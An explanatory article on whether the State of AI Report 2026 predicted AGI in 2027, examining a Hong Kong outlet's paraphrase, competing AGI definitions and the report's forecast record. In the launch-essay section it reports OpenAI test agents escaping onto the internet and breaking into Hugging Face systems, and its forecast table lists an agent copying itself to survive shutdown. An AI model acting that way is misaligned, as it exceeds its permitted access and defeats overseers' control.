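# Did the State of AI Report 2026 predict AGI in 2027? The wording, the definition and how to judge the forecast

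## The claim and the report it cites

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across a very wide range of mental tasks. There is no agreed threshold for it, and forecasters' dates for reaching it range from the next year or two to the second half of the century. The venture capital firm Air Street Capital published its State of AI Report 2026, the ninth in a yearly series of slide decks about the field, on 8 October 2026. The report closes with nine forecasts for the next twelve months. The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027", which is at the early end of the range.

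A month later, in November 2026, the Hong Kong outlet etnet (經濟通) reported a fuller version of the forecast. It said the State of AI Report confidently predicts that AGI will surpass broad human intelligence in 2027. etnet is a financial news and market data service from the group behind the *Hong Kong Economic Times*. Its readers follow share prices, so a venture capital firm's slide deck is ordinary material for it.

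Searches in Traditional Chinese and in English, combining the outlet's name with Air Street Capital, AGI and 2027, did not find the article, so its exact wording remains unchecked. The wording matters because a single word can change the claim. The confident tone may have come from the reporter or from the translation into English. The idea of surpassing human intelligence could have arisen the same way, since a reporter writing in Chinese has to explain the abbreviation AGI, and a short explanation can easily add to the term's meaning.

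As it stands in English, the claim contains four statements that a reader can check one at a time:

1. The report makes the forecast. Its published list of forecasts settles this.
2. The report makes the forecast confidently. Checking this takes a stated probability, or at least some wording around the forecast that shows how sure its author was.
3. The forecast concerns AI that surpasses broad human intelligence. This turns on what AGI means in the report, and on whether "match" became "surpass" on the way to Hong Kong.
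4. The date is 2027. There is a small wrinkle here, since twelve months from publication end in October 2027, while the calendar year runs on to December.

The two words on the list confirm that the forecast exists and that its date is 2027. They don't confirm the claims about confidence and surpassing, which make the story striking. Even if all four statements describe the report accurately, AGI may not arrive as forecast.

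### The State of AI Report

Nathan Benaich, the founder and general partner of Air Street Capital, writes and edits the report. He started it in 2018 with Ian Hogarth, who was co-author until 2022. Benaich has been the only named author since then, and the firm's team helps produce it. The report covers research, industry, politics, safety and forecasts, according to Benaich's reference page on the project's website, *State of AI Report*. In 2025 he added a large survey of people who work with AI. The first two editions came out in June and all later ones in October. All are free to download.

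The 2026 edition has 244 slides, according to Lee (2026), a Korean analysis titled *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary for Korean users of the PyTorch programming library, gives the same count and has the same two words in last place.

Benaich's (2026) launch essay in *State of AI Report 2026* picks out the year's main stories from the report's 244 slides. He describes a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building AI. He also covers less flattering news, such as the OpenAI test agents that got out onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

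Benaich has help producing the report. In the summer of 2026, he advertised for a research assistant to spend about 30 days researching developments, building slides, checking facts and coordinating peer review, for up to $3,000. This kind of review can catch a wrong number on a slide, but it is much less useful for a forecast, which nobody can check in advance.

Each edition ends with a set of forecasts for the following twelve months, and a year later Benaich grades each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. The State of AI Report's public predictions index lists every forecast since 2018 and lets readers vote on those still open. Some are easy to grade. In 2020, the report forecast that the chip company NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. NVIDIA gave up the deal in February 2022, and the forecast was recorded as a hit.

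Benaich counted two of the ten forecasts in the 2025 edition as hits, five as partial and three as misses. One of the partial hits concerned local opposition to data centers in the United States. The opposition emerged, but its effect on the November elections was still unclear at the time of grading. Lee reports that the 2026 edition contains a rule for such cases, under which a forecast with several conditions must meet all of them to pass.

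Benaich grades his own predictions, so he has an obvious temptation to be lenient. But he publishes the grades next to the original wording, and he has written essays on the failures with titles like "Why we were wrong about humanoids". This gives readers what they need to dispute a grade, which few AI forecasters do.

### Benaich's stake in AI companies

Benaich has invested in AI since 2013. Air Street Capital makes investments of $500,000 to $10 million in young AI companies in the United States and Europe. In the launch essay, Benaich names five companies from his portfolio: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and Profluent. As evidence in the passage on robots and simulated worlds, he describes results from three companies, including Wayve and Odyssey, and he discloses that he has invested in both. Wayve's system turns recorded driving scenes into simulations that respond to an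 AI driver's steering and braking. Odyssey's system has helped robot arms learn from tens of hours of demonstrations.

A venture capital firm buys shares in a company early and hopes to sell them years later, when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger one buys it. In the meantime, the firm needs outside investors to put money into its next fund. Selling shares and raising money are both easier when people expect a great deal from AI soon, and a widely read report with AGI on its list for the coming year adds at least a little to that expectation.

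On the reference page, Benaich nevertheless calls the report independent, explaining that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. This doesn't contradict the report's financial interest in its subject, but readers who see "independent" in a news item will probably assume that the report has no such interest either.

It is harder to say how much this interest affects the forecast. AGI in 2027 would be bad for some start-ups. Air Street's investments include software for single trades or industries, which is vulnerable when general AI systems improve. Benaich's essay gives an example from February 2026, when Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product with add-ons for legal, financial and marketing work, unsettled the software market, and software shares lost nearly $285 billion in value in two weeks. The shares recovered sharply later in the year, but a system that could do most mental work would put far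 more pressure on small software companies than a set of add-ons did. Benaich also does not list Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the companies he places at the frontier, among his investments in the essay.

His stake is easier to connect with other passages. For example, he argues that Europe needs sustained spending on researchers, computing power and energy if it wants a credible alternative to American AI, and his firm's investments include European AI companies.

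Concern for reputation could also make a forecaster either more careful or bolder. A wrong forecast stays on the scorecard permanently, which should encourage care. But the scorecard already has plenty of misses, so one more would do little damage, while a bold forecast attracts attention immediately. etnet's story is a small example. These incentives are not evidence about when AGI will arrive, but they are a good reason to compare Benaich's date with those of people who do not invest in AI for a living.

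### AGI, superintelligence and two forecasting terms

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that exceeds human ability across the wide range of tasks on which AGI matches it. Neither term has an agreed definition, as Benaich (2025) warns in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, the previous year's edition as reposted on a Chinese website.

Google DeepMind researchers tried to define the gap between AGI and ASI in their paper *From AGI to ASI*. According to *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the paper by AI寒武纪, a system counts as AGI when it performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, it must outdo, in almost every field, what tens of thousands of experts could achieve by working together for ten years. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is not ASI by this definition because it is superhuman only at that game.

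Those two standards are far apart. A system might do better than most people at most mental work, and so surpass human intelligence in an everyday sense, without coming close to the output of ten thousand experts. The claim that etnet reported could refer to any level between the two. It is stronger than a claim that AI will match people, but how much stronger depends on whether the comparison is with a typical adult or with the leading specialists in each field.

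A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a panel, it is the middle answer. Suppose five people forecast AGI in 2028, 2032, 2050, 2080 and "never". The median is 2050, although two of the five expect AGI within a few years and one does not expect it at all. Lee gives the real example of LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median for AGI was 2050 in a spring 2026 survey. A headline reporting this as "experts say AGI will come in 2050" would hide the panel's disagreement.

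The same caution applies to one person's forecast. Someone whose median is 2035 may still see a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so its arrival then would not contradict their forecast. When a year is printed without a probability, readers cannot tell whether it is the forecaster's median or a long shot the forecaster thought worth recording.

A resolution criterion is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. With one, people who disagree about AI can still agree about the result. LEAP's members answered a question with a fairly demanding test. AI had to outperform experts in the top tenth of their field on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person would cost. Each of those numbers is debatable, and measuring 90% of non-physical work would take a lot of effort, but everyone on the panel was estimating the date of the same event.

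Some of Benaich's own forecasts for the coming year contain part of such a test. In one, he predicts that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without any upgrade to the underlying model. That forecast specifies an amount, a period and a condition, but not which agent or which tasks count. "AGI 2027" specifies only a year and, as Lee points out, doesn't define AGI.

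## What the report says about AGI in 2027

Benaich published the 2026 edition as a PDF of slides, which is the report itself, along with a public list of the forecasts, a set of web pages called Explore that cover the slides by topic, a video presentation and the launch essay. These versions can differ slightly. PyTorchKR noticed that some charts on the Explore pages come from an earlier draft than the final PDF, and gives the trial stage of one drug as an example. The PDF is the version to trust where they disagree.

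The public list, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives the AGI forecast in two words followed by a full stop. PyTorchKR's summary, which draws on both the PDF and the Explore pages, has the same two words. The list labels the forecast "Research" and tags it as still open, but gives no probability, threshold or reason.

### The nine forecasts

The other eight forecasts are much more specific. The table paraphrases them in the order of the public list, with Benaich's label for each. The last column gives Lee's opinion of how hard each forecast will be to grade a year later from public information.

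| Forecast | Label | Difficulty of grading, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard adopts a rule on who is liable in disputes over purchases by AI agents | Policy | Easy |
| After a month of work for customers, an agent fails half as often on new tasks, with the same underlying model | Research | Hard |
| A US regulator or exchange blames an unusual share price move on small investors' AI agents placing similar orders | Industry | Easy |
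| A cyberattack led by AI steals all the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a leading lab's closed frontier model | Safety | Medium |
| A US state obliges businesses to accept cancellations and claims that consumers make through AI agents | Policy | Easy |
| An autonomous AI team, choosing its own agenda, does better model research than a human-led team with the same time and computing power | Research | Hard |
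| An agent already in use copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after the original shuts down | Safety | Medium |
| US AI labs officially launch products that help others defend against cyberattacks by frontier AI | Safety | Easy |
| "AGI 2027." | Research | Impossible |

The first forecast names two companies and the kind of rule one of them has to adopt. Card networks publish their rules, so anyone can check whether it came true. The forecast about an autonomous AI team is harder to grade, because somebody has to decide what counts as better research. Even so, it requires that both teams get the same time and computing power and that the AI team set its own agenda, so a system that only ran experiments chosen by people would not qualify.

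"AGI 2027" is a noun and a year, and it is the only one of the 78 forecasts on the list since 2018 that has no verb. The verb in a forecast usually specifies what has to happen. Without one, "AGI 2027" could mean that a company announces AGI in 2027, that outside testers conclude a system has reached it, or that a lab builds such a system that year without disclosing it. Each of these would require different evidence.

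The 2026 edition is the first in which AGI itself is the predicted event. Five forecasts from the 2021 and 2022 editions contain the word, but only to describe companies or their research. One, for example, was that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an organization focused on AGI.

The forecast also falls short of Benaich's own standard. In *The Calls We Got Right*, from the State of AI Report, he describes its forecasts as "written to be graded". On the State of AI Report (2026) page about grading forecasts, he promises that each one will have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". "AGI 2027" names an event and gives a rough deadline, but no threshold.

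An earlier forecast on the list had the same problem. In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives. They later marked the forecast as partly correct, adding that it was not entirely clear how to evaluate it. A vague forecast about the popularity of a research method does little harm, but many more people will repeat one about AGI, each with their own idea of what it means.

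Benaich also promises never to edit a forecast's wording after publication. This stops him from quietly improving a forecast once he knows the result, but it means he would have to publish any later definition of AGI separately.

Benaich sometimes writes at more length about individual forecasts. His index of the project's publications lists essays on eight of the ten forecasts in the 2025 edition, including one on AI agents that shop for people, which discusses that forecast's threshold of 5% of online sales. The index lists no essay on the AGI forecast, but it lists none on the other new forecasts either.

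### The reason for the forecast

One of the Explore pages covers the forecasts for 2027, and Lee quotes its sentence about AGI in a Korean translation. Translated back into English, it means roughly that AI is advancing so fast that Benaich expects AGI in 2027. Lee found no other reason for the forecast and no supporting calculation.

The sentence gives more information than the two words on the list. If "expects" is a faithful translation, Benaich thinks AGI in 2027 is likely, or at least more likely than not, rather than a long shot he included because it would matter so much if it came true. But the sentence has been translated twice, and either translation could have strengthened or weakened the verb. The English original would be better evidence than any retelling.

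Fast progress is an incomplete reason to expect AGI in 2027, because the date also depends on the gap between what AI systems can do now and what they would have to do to qualify as AGI. Benaich would need to say what AGI requires before anyone could estimate that gap. Lee makes much the same objection. He accepts that the report has plenty of evidence of fast progress, but he finds nothing in it that connects that progress to AGI.

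Lee also quotes Benaich's general caution that the forecasts are outlooks to revisit, not observed results. The rest of the Explore pages include similar cautions, and PyTorchKR was struck by how often Benaich explains what a number does *not* measure. For instance, he warns readers not to add the power that data centers have contracted for to the power they already use, and not to mistake governments' pledges for money spent. The caution about forecasts is much less specific. It applies equally to all nine, so it doesn't show whether he is more confident about AGI than about a new rule at Visa.

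The report's tenth anniversary may be another reason for the choice of 2027. Lee writes that AGI would arrive in the anniversary year, and suggests that the forecast is closer to a declaration for the occasion than to a serious measurement. If so, it may be unfair to score its accuracy. However, Lee doesn't quote Benaich on the anniversary, so the connection could be his own. The 2027 edition would be the tenth, but the first came out in June 2018, so the tenth anniversary is not until June 2028.

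The forecast's form fits Lee's suggestion, since two words and a full stop look more like a slogan than a prediction. They also resemble the title of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, although Benaich doesn't mention it in the list or the launch essay. However, he put the line among the open forecasts, which readers can vote on and which, according to the page, will all be assessed in 2027. Nothing on the list marks it as a joke or a toast, so readers are entitled to treat it as a forecast like the others, whatever mood he wrote it in.

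Benaich may have given a probability or a fuller reason when he presented the forecasts in the video, and either would count as much as one in print. Anyone who wants to be sure how confident he was can watch that part.

### The launch essay

Benaich's launch essay for the report never uses the term AGI. It highlights three of the nine forecasts: the agent that halves its failure rate, the autonomous AI team and the cyberdefense products. Benaich says the first would be a practical measure of continual learning, which means learning on the job after training has ended, and he considers the cyberdefense products inevitable. The essay mentions superintelligence only as a subject that has spread from AI circles to a White House executive order.

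The subtitle of the version of Benaich's essay *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026) in his firm's newsletter lists four themes: AI that builds AI, AI in the physical world, the booming business of running AI models, and growing cyber risks. The essay does not mention that the report forecasts AGI.

The omission is weak evidence that Benaich doesn't believe the forecast. He left out six of the nine forecasts, so a random selection would have had a two-in-three chance of excluding this one. The other five he left out include the theft of a frontier model's weights, which is a serious subject. A two-word forecast also leaves little to discuss in an essay. He links to the full list in the essay and invites readers to vote, so he was not hiding the forecast.

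But the omission of AGI is slight evidence that he wasn't nearly certain it would arrive within about a year. AGI would matter more than anything else on the list, so an author with that much confidence would probably mention it in an essay on the most important developments in AI. The omission is compatible with almost any lower level of confidence, including a belief that AGI in 2027 is fairly likely.

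The essay also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it and each generation speeds up the next. Many arguments for an early AGI depend on this process because it would make progress much faster than human researchers could. Benaich gives a small example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose autoresearch project has an AI agent edit the code that trains a model, run a five-minute experiment and keep the change if it helps. The agent repeats this overnight on a single chip. Benaich considers this useful, but adds that sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement "remains to be demonstrated".

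This passage doesn't contradict "AGI 2027". Benaich was describing October 2026, almost fifteen months before the end of the forecast year. AI could also match people across a wide range of tasks without being able to improve itself unaided, just as most people can't design a better brain. The passage matters more if he expects AGI to come through recursive self-improvement, because then a necessary step was still missing when he made the forecast. He doesn't say how he expects AGI to come about.

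The next ability he wants to see in AI is what he calls scientific taste, which means choosing experiments, recognizing promising directions and knowing when to give up on a familiar approach. Good human researchers do all of this, so by his own account AI still had something to learn in October 2026. He also calls the best models' abilities uneven, or "spiky".

Yet the essay is optimistic about these gaps. Benaich expects AI systems to lose many of today's weaknesses as the models and the tools around them improve together. His forecast about the autonomous AI team assumes progress in scientific taste in particular, since a team that sets its own agenda has to decide what is worth studying. If the forecast comes true, AI will have beaten people at one of the more demanding kinds of mental work. That would not settle whether AI could match them at most other kinds. Still, although the essay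 leaves out AGI, the forecast comes from the same outlook as "AGI 2027".

Benaich gave the forecast two words in a long report, but other writers presented it as one of the report's main messages. Lee and PyTorchKR both put "AGI 2027" in their headlines, and etnet reported it as news.

### The etnet claim compared with the report

The word "confidently" is the hardest part of the etnet claim to judge. The line has no "may" or "could", so a reporter could fairly describe its tone as confident. The sentence Lee quotes also points to a real expectation.

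"Confidently" describes how the forecast sounds, but Benaich's published wording doesn't show how sure he is. He writes every forecast as a flat statement. For example, he states that Visa or Mastercard introduces a rule and that a US state passes a law, without giving a probability for either. He doesn't present the forecasts as near-certainties. On the grading page, the State of AI Report describes most of its forecasts as events with a low base rate, meaning that such things rarely happen in any given year. Benaich adds that he prefers forecasts that are wrong in an informative way.

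The forecast doesn't use the word "surpass" or compare AI with human intelligence, so adding the word makes the claim stronger. The closest item on the list is a separate forecast that an AI team will beat human-led research, which covers only one kind of work. A reporter summarizing the list could have merged the two forecasts.

| Part of the etnet claim | What Benaich published | Result |
|---|---|---|
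| The report makes the forecast | "AGI 2027." is the last of nine forecasts on the public list, and PyTorchKR quotes the same words | Supported |
| It makes the forecast confidently | The line has no hedge, but there is no probability in the list, the essay or the sentence that Lee quotes | Unsupported as a degree of confidence, though fair as a description of tone |
| AGI will surpass broad human intelligence | The forecast has only the term AGI, with no comparison to people | Changed, and made stronger |
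| This will happen in 2027 | The year is in the forecast, without a month or day | Supported |

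## What AGI means in the forecast

etnet's word "surpass" makes the forecast stronger only if Benaich uses AGI to mean AI that matches people. A year earlier, he did. The 2025 edition has slides of definitions near the front, and on one of them Benaich uses AGI for machines that could match "the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks", and ASI for machines that could then exceed it.

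By that definition, AI that surpasses broad human intelligence is ASI. If Benaich still used the terms this way in October 2026, he forecast AGI, but etnet's report of the forecast described ASI.

### Whether the 2026 edition has a definition

It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 PDF repeats, changes or drops the slide. Lee's objection that the forecast lacks a definition holds for the State of AI Report's public list and for Benaich's launch essay. It may not hold for the whole report, because a definition at the front of a slide deck normally applies to the forecasts at the back. The opening slides are worth checking before repeating the objection.

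Until someone finds a newer definition, the 2025 slide is the best guide to what Benaich means by AGI. Its definition is more demanding than the word "match" suggests, because a machine that matched the full range of human ability at any kind of mental work would have to keep up with the leading specialists. The word "all" also means that an AI that could do every kind of paid mental work except one would not be AGI by this definition.

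Other parts of the wording make the forecast easier to meet. The machines only have to be capable of the work, so AGI could arrive before any employer uses it. Benaich also uses the plural "machines", so several specialized systems might qualify together, although "general" suggests a single system that can do everything.

He doesn't always keep to this definition. In his launch essay for the same edition, in Air Street Press (2025), he writes about "superintelligent agents" when discussing AlphaZero, a program whose strategies helped four chess grandmasters improve their play. AlphaZero is superhuman only at board games, which are a small part of the full range of human ability. He also uses "AGI" loosely in his notes on the State of AI Report's scorecard. When he graded a 2022 forecast about NVIDIA and an organization focused on AGI, he counted the start-ups Cohere, Inflection and Adept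 as "AGI orgs", so the term described the companies' goal.

Benaich's 2025 essay in Air Street Press also contains the line "RIP AGI, long live Superintelligence". It attributes the change of name to technology executives and calls their new mission "provocative, undefined, and exciting". A year later he used the term AGI again in a forecast, but did not define it on the list. The slide shows what he means by AGI when he uses the term carefully, but he may have used it more loosely in the two-word forecast.

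### Matching and surpassing

The etnet reporter may have had a good reason to write "surpass", since many definitions of AGI mention both matching and surpassing people. According to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, the term commonly refers to AI that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

The word "surpass" has also been part of how AGI is defined from the start. The physicist Mark Avrum Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In the definition from that year that METR quotes, AGI would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Some current definitions, including OpenAI's and the one that the LEAP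 panel used, go further and require AI to do better than people. A reporter who looked up AGI to explain it in Chinese could easily have come across one of these definitions.

"Match or exceed" sets the threshold at matching, just as a job advertisement for "five or more years of experience" sets the minimum at five. A reporter who shortens the phrase to "surpass" raises the threshold.

A better argument for "surpass" is that AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". If AI improved evenly, it would match people in every area at about the same time and surpass them soon afterwards, so the choice of definition would make little difference to the date. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that jagged abilities make this unlikely, and that AI may meet the various definitions at very different times.

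By the time AI matches people at the tasks it does worst, it will probably be far ahead of them at the tasks it does best. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the beginning, in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*. A reporter could fairly write that such a system surpasses human intelligence in many ways. But "broad" suggests that it surpasses people at most tasks, and a system could qualify as AGI without doing that.

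The paraphrase is defensible as an explanation of what people generally mean by AGI, but it poorly describes what Benaich meant by it in 2025, because he used a separate term for machines that exceed human ability.

Definitions of ASI also differ on how far AI must exceed people. A system slightly better than the best human specialist at every mental task would be ASI by Benaich's 2025 definition, because it exceeds the full range of human ability. Genewein and colleagues would place it below ASI, because it couldn't outdo a large organization of experts. But they say that even a system that only matches experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their definitions of AGI and ASI. This middle ground has no common name, but "surpass broad human intelligence" describes it quite well.

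In September 2026, two prominent figures argued about AGI without settling these points. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the business research firm Forrester, faults Huang for never defining the term. It faults Marcus for shifting the argument from a definition he had helped to write to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like superintelligence.

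Benaich published his forecast a month later. If Huang was right that AGI had already arrived, the forecast date was a year too late. If AGI must meet Marcus's ten requirements, "AGI 2027" is close to a forecast of superintelligence.

### Which tasks and which people

A definition of AGI also has to specify which tasks count, how many of them AI must be able to do, and which people it must match or outperform. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say "most" tasks, but they count different tasks and compare AI with different people.

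OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The natural comparison is with people who do the work for a living, since an accountant's work is valuable because most people can't do it. To "outperform" the accountant, a system must do the work better than the accountant does. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while someone supervises every step.

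"Most" is the lenient word in the charter, but it is vague. It could mean most kinds of task, most working hours or most of what employers pay in wages. Farming, cooking, cleaning and nursing take up many of the world's working hours, so AI that outperformed people at every desk job could still fall short if measured by hours. It would do better if measured by wages, because desk jobs tend to pay more. The definition doesn't exclude physical work, so robots may matter too.

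Genewein and colleagues define AGI as reaching the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, a standard that isn't based on jobs. Their paper has changed since it came out in June 2026, but AI寒武纪's summary from that month already gives the same definition.

The median human is a low standard for specialized work. Someone picked at random probably can't translate a contract, write a working program or read an X-ray, so AI can outperform that person at such tasks without being good enough to hire. The standard is much higher for tasks that nearly everyone does well, such as following a film or remembering what a colleague said yesterday. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, sets a high standard for professional work and includes ordinary abilities only when a job depends on them.

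Comparing AI with people is also difficult because people keep getting better tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task. To avoid this problem, they compare AGI with individuals as they are today, and ASI with a team of experts who may use only the technology of 2010. The ASI must also finish the same work much faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less.

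These definitions are deliberately rough. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, an idea they take from the Legg–Hutter score. This theoretical measure averages how well a system does over every task that a computer could specify, with more weight on simpler tasks. On a continuum, the exact location of AGI matters little as long as ASI is much further along. A rough definition is therefore enough for a paper about what comes after AGI, but it doesn't help much with a forecast for a specific year, because progress through the range that might count as AGI could easily take more than a year.

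Benaich's 2025 definition, like OpenAI's, concerns economically valuable tasks and, like Google DeepMind's, requires AI only to match people. But it applies to "all" tasks where the other two apply to "most", which may make it the hardest of the three to satisfy, since outperforming people at most kinds of work could well be easier than matching them at every kind. This complicates the comparison with etnet's version. "Surpass" is stronger than "match" for the same set of tasks, but a reader who took etnet's claim to mean AI that beats people at most things might have in mind something easier to achieve than the AGI on Benaich's slide.

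OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI financially, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That would be simple to check, since companies publish audited accounts. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

### A score across ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a testable definition. The group has more than thirty members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marcus, who usually disagree with each other about AI. They require AGI to "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility, which is the breadth of a person's abilities, and proficiency, which is how good the person is at each one.

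To turn this into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it from over a century of cognitive test data, using statistics to find which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. *A Minimal Dynamical Model* describes how the broad abilities became a standard for AI.

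*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) starts from a psychologist's list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks's group left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based ten AI abilities on the rest.

Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. These scores illustrate the method, but they are out of date because companies have since released much stronger models.

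| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Judge whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
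| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
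| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 is a good example of jagged ability because it got full marks in mathematics but none in memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

The definition specifies tasks but lets testers choose the test questions. Testers can rephrase questions or use new ones, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training a model on a known set. But two careful testers may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and leave readers to decide whether a tester's judgment is reasonable.

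*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for breadth. The ten abilities are fixed in advance, so nobody can drop one after seeing where a system does badly. But the paper also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on prompts from a person. OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous" systems, is clearer on that point.

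The equal weights are also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that others could be reasonable. The psychologist's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AI test counts them separately and so gives memory 20% of the total. If memory counted as one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 61%. The weights therefore matter less than one might expect for that model, and they don't affect the 100% threshold, which requires full marks in every ability.

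Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably miss a few points in mathematics or music. This definition therefore sets a higher standard for matching humans than Google DeepMind's, which only requires AI to match the median person at most tasks.

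A total score can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. Developers can partly cover up this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as a full record of earlier conversations. The model then appears to remember, but the method takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks.

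The paper defines superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. It uses a third term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's definition of AGI is closer to Replacement AI than to the ten abilities, because it is also about work.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab releases a system called Heron in November 2027. Testers sort mental work into ten groups of tasks and compare Heron with people in each. It beats the top experts in four: programming, mathematics, translation and medical diagnosis. In five others, including planning and understanding video, it does as well as the median person or somewhat better. It does badly in the last group, learning on the job. After a month in an office, it still makes the mistakes it made on the first day, however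 often people correct it.

| Definition | Does Heron meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Benaich in 2025 | No | It doesn't match people at all economically valuable tasks |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Unclear | It depends on how much paid work the four strongest groups cover |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Yes | It reaches the median person's level in nine groups out of ten |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Its poor learning keeps it below 100% |
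| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | No | It is far from outdoing large teams of experts at virtually everything |

The answer "yes" assumes the ten groups are about equal in size. If learning on the job were half of all mental work, Heron would no longer reach the median on most tasks.

OpenAI's definition is the hardest to apply. Heron clearly outperforms professionals in four groups, but its results in the other five are weak evidence of how it compares with professionals, because the comparison there was with the median person. An event planner, for example, is much better at planning events than most people. Heron might qualify if the four strong groups made up 60% of economically valuable work, but it almost certainly wouldn't if they made up 30%. Its supervisors could also argue that it isn't highly autonomous because it needs the same correction every day.

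Heron might get a respectable total on the ten-ability test, perhaps 80%. It would still not be AGI, and the total would barely reflect how frustrating it was to work with.

A newspaper could still report that Heron "surpasses broad human intelligence". Heron beats most people at most things and the best people at several, so many readers would accept that description. Others would object that any office trainee learns faster. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because the phrase has no defined threshold.

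Now suppose that an update brings Heron up to the median person's level at learning on the job. It still meets Google DeepMind's definition, as it did before the update. It probably still scores below 100% on the ten-ability test, because the median person isn't a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Whether it meets Benaich's 2025 definition depends on what he meant by "the full range of human cognitive ability". If he meant every kind of ability at an ordinary level, the updated Heron is AGI and "AGI 2027" comes true a month before the deadline. If the range extends to the best specialists, Heron fails in six groups out of ten.

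## How accurate the report's earlier forecasts were

By October 2026, Benaich had graded 69 forecasts from the 2018 to 2025 editions, working with Hogarth on the early ones. The State of AI Report's accuracy page lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The strict hit rate counts only full hits, which gives 33 ÷ 69, or 48%. The half-credit rate counts each partial hit as half a hit, which adds 6.5 to the total and gives 39.5 ÷ 69, or 57%. Benaich's yearly table uses the half-credit rate and calls it "accuracy", which readers could mistake for the share of forecasts that came fully true.

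| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| **Total** | **69** | **33** | **13** | **23** | **48%** | **57%** |

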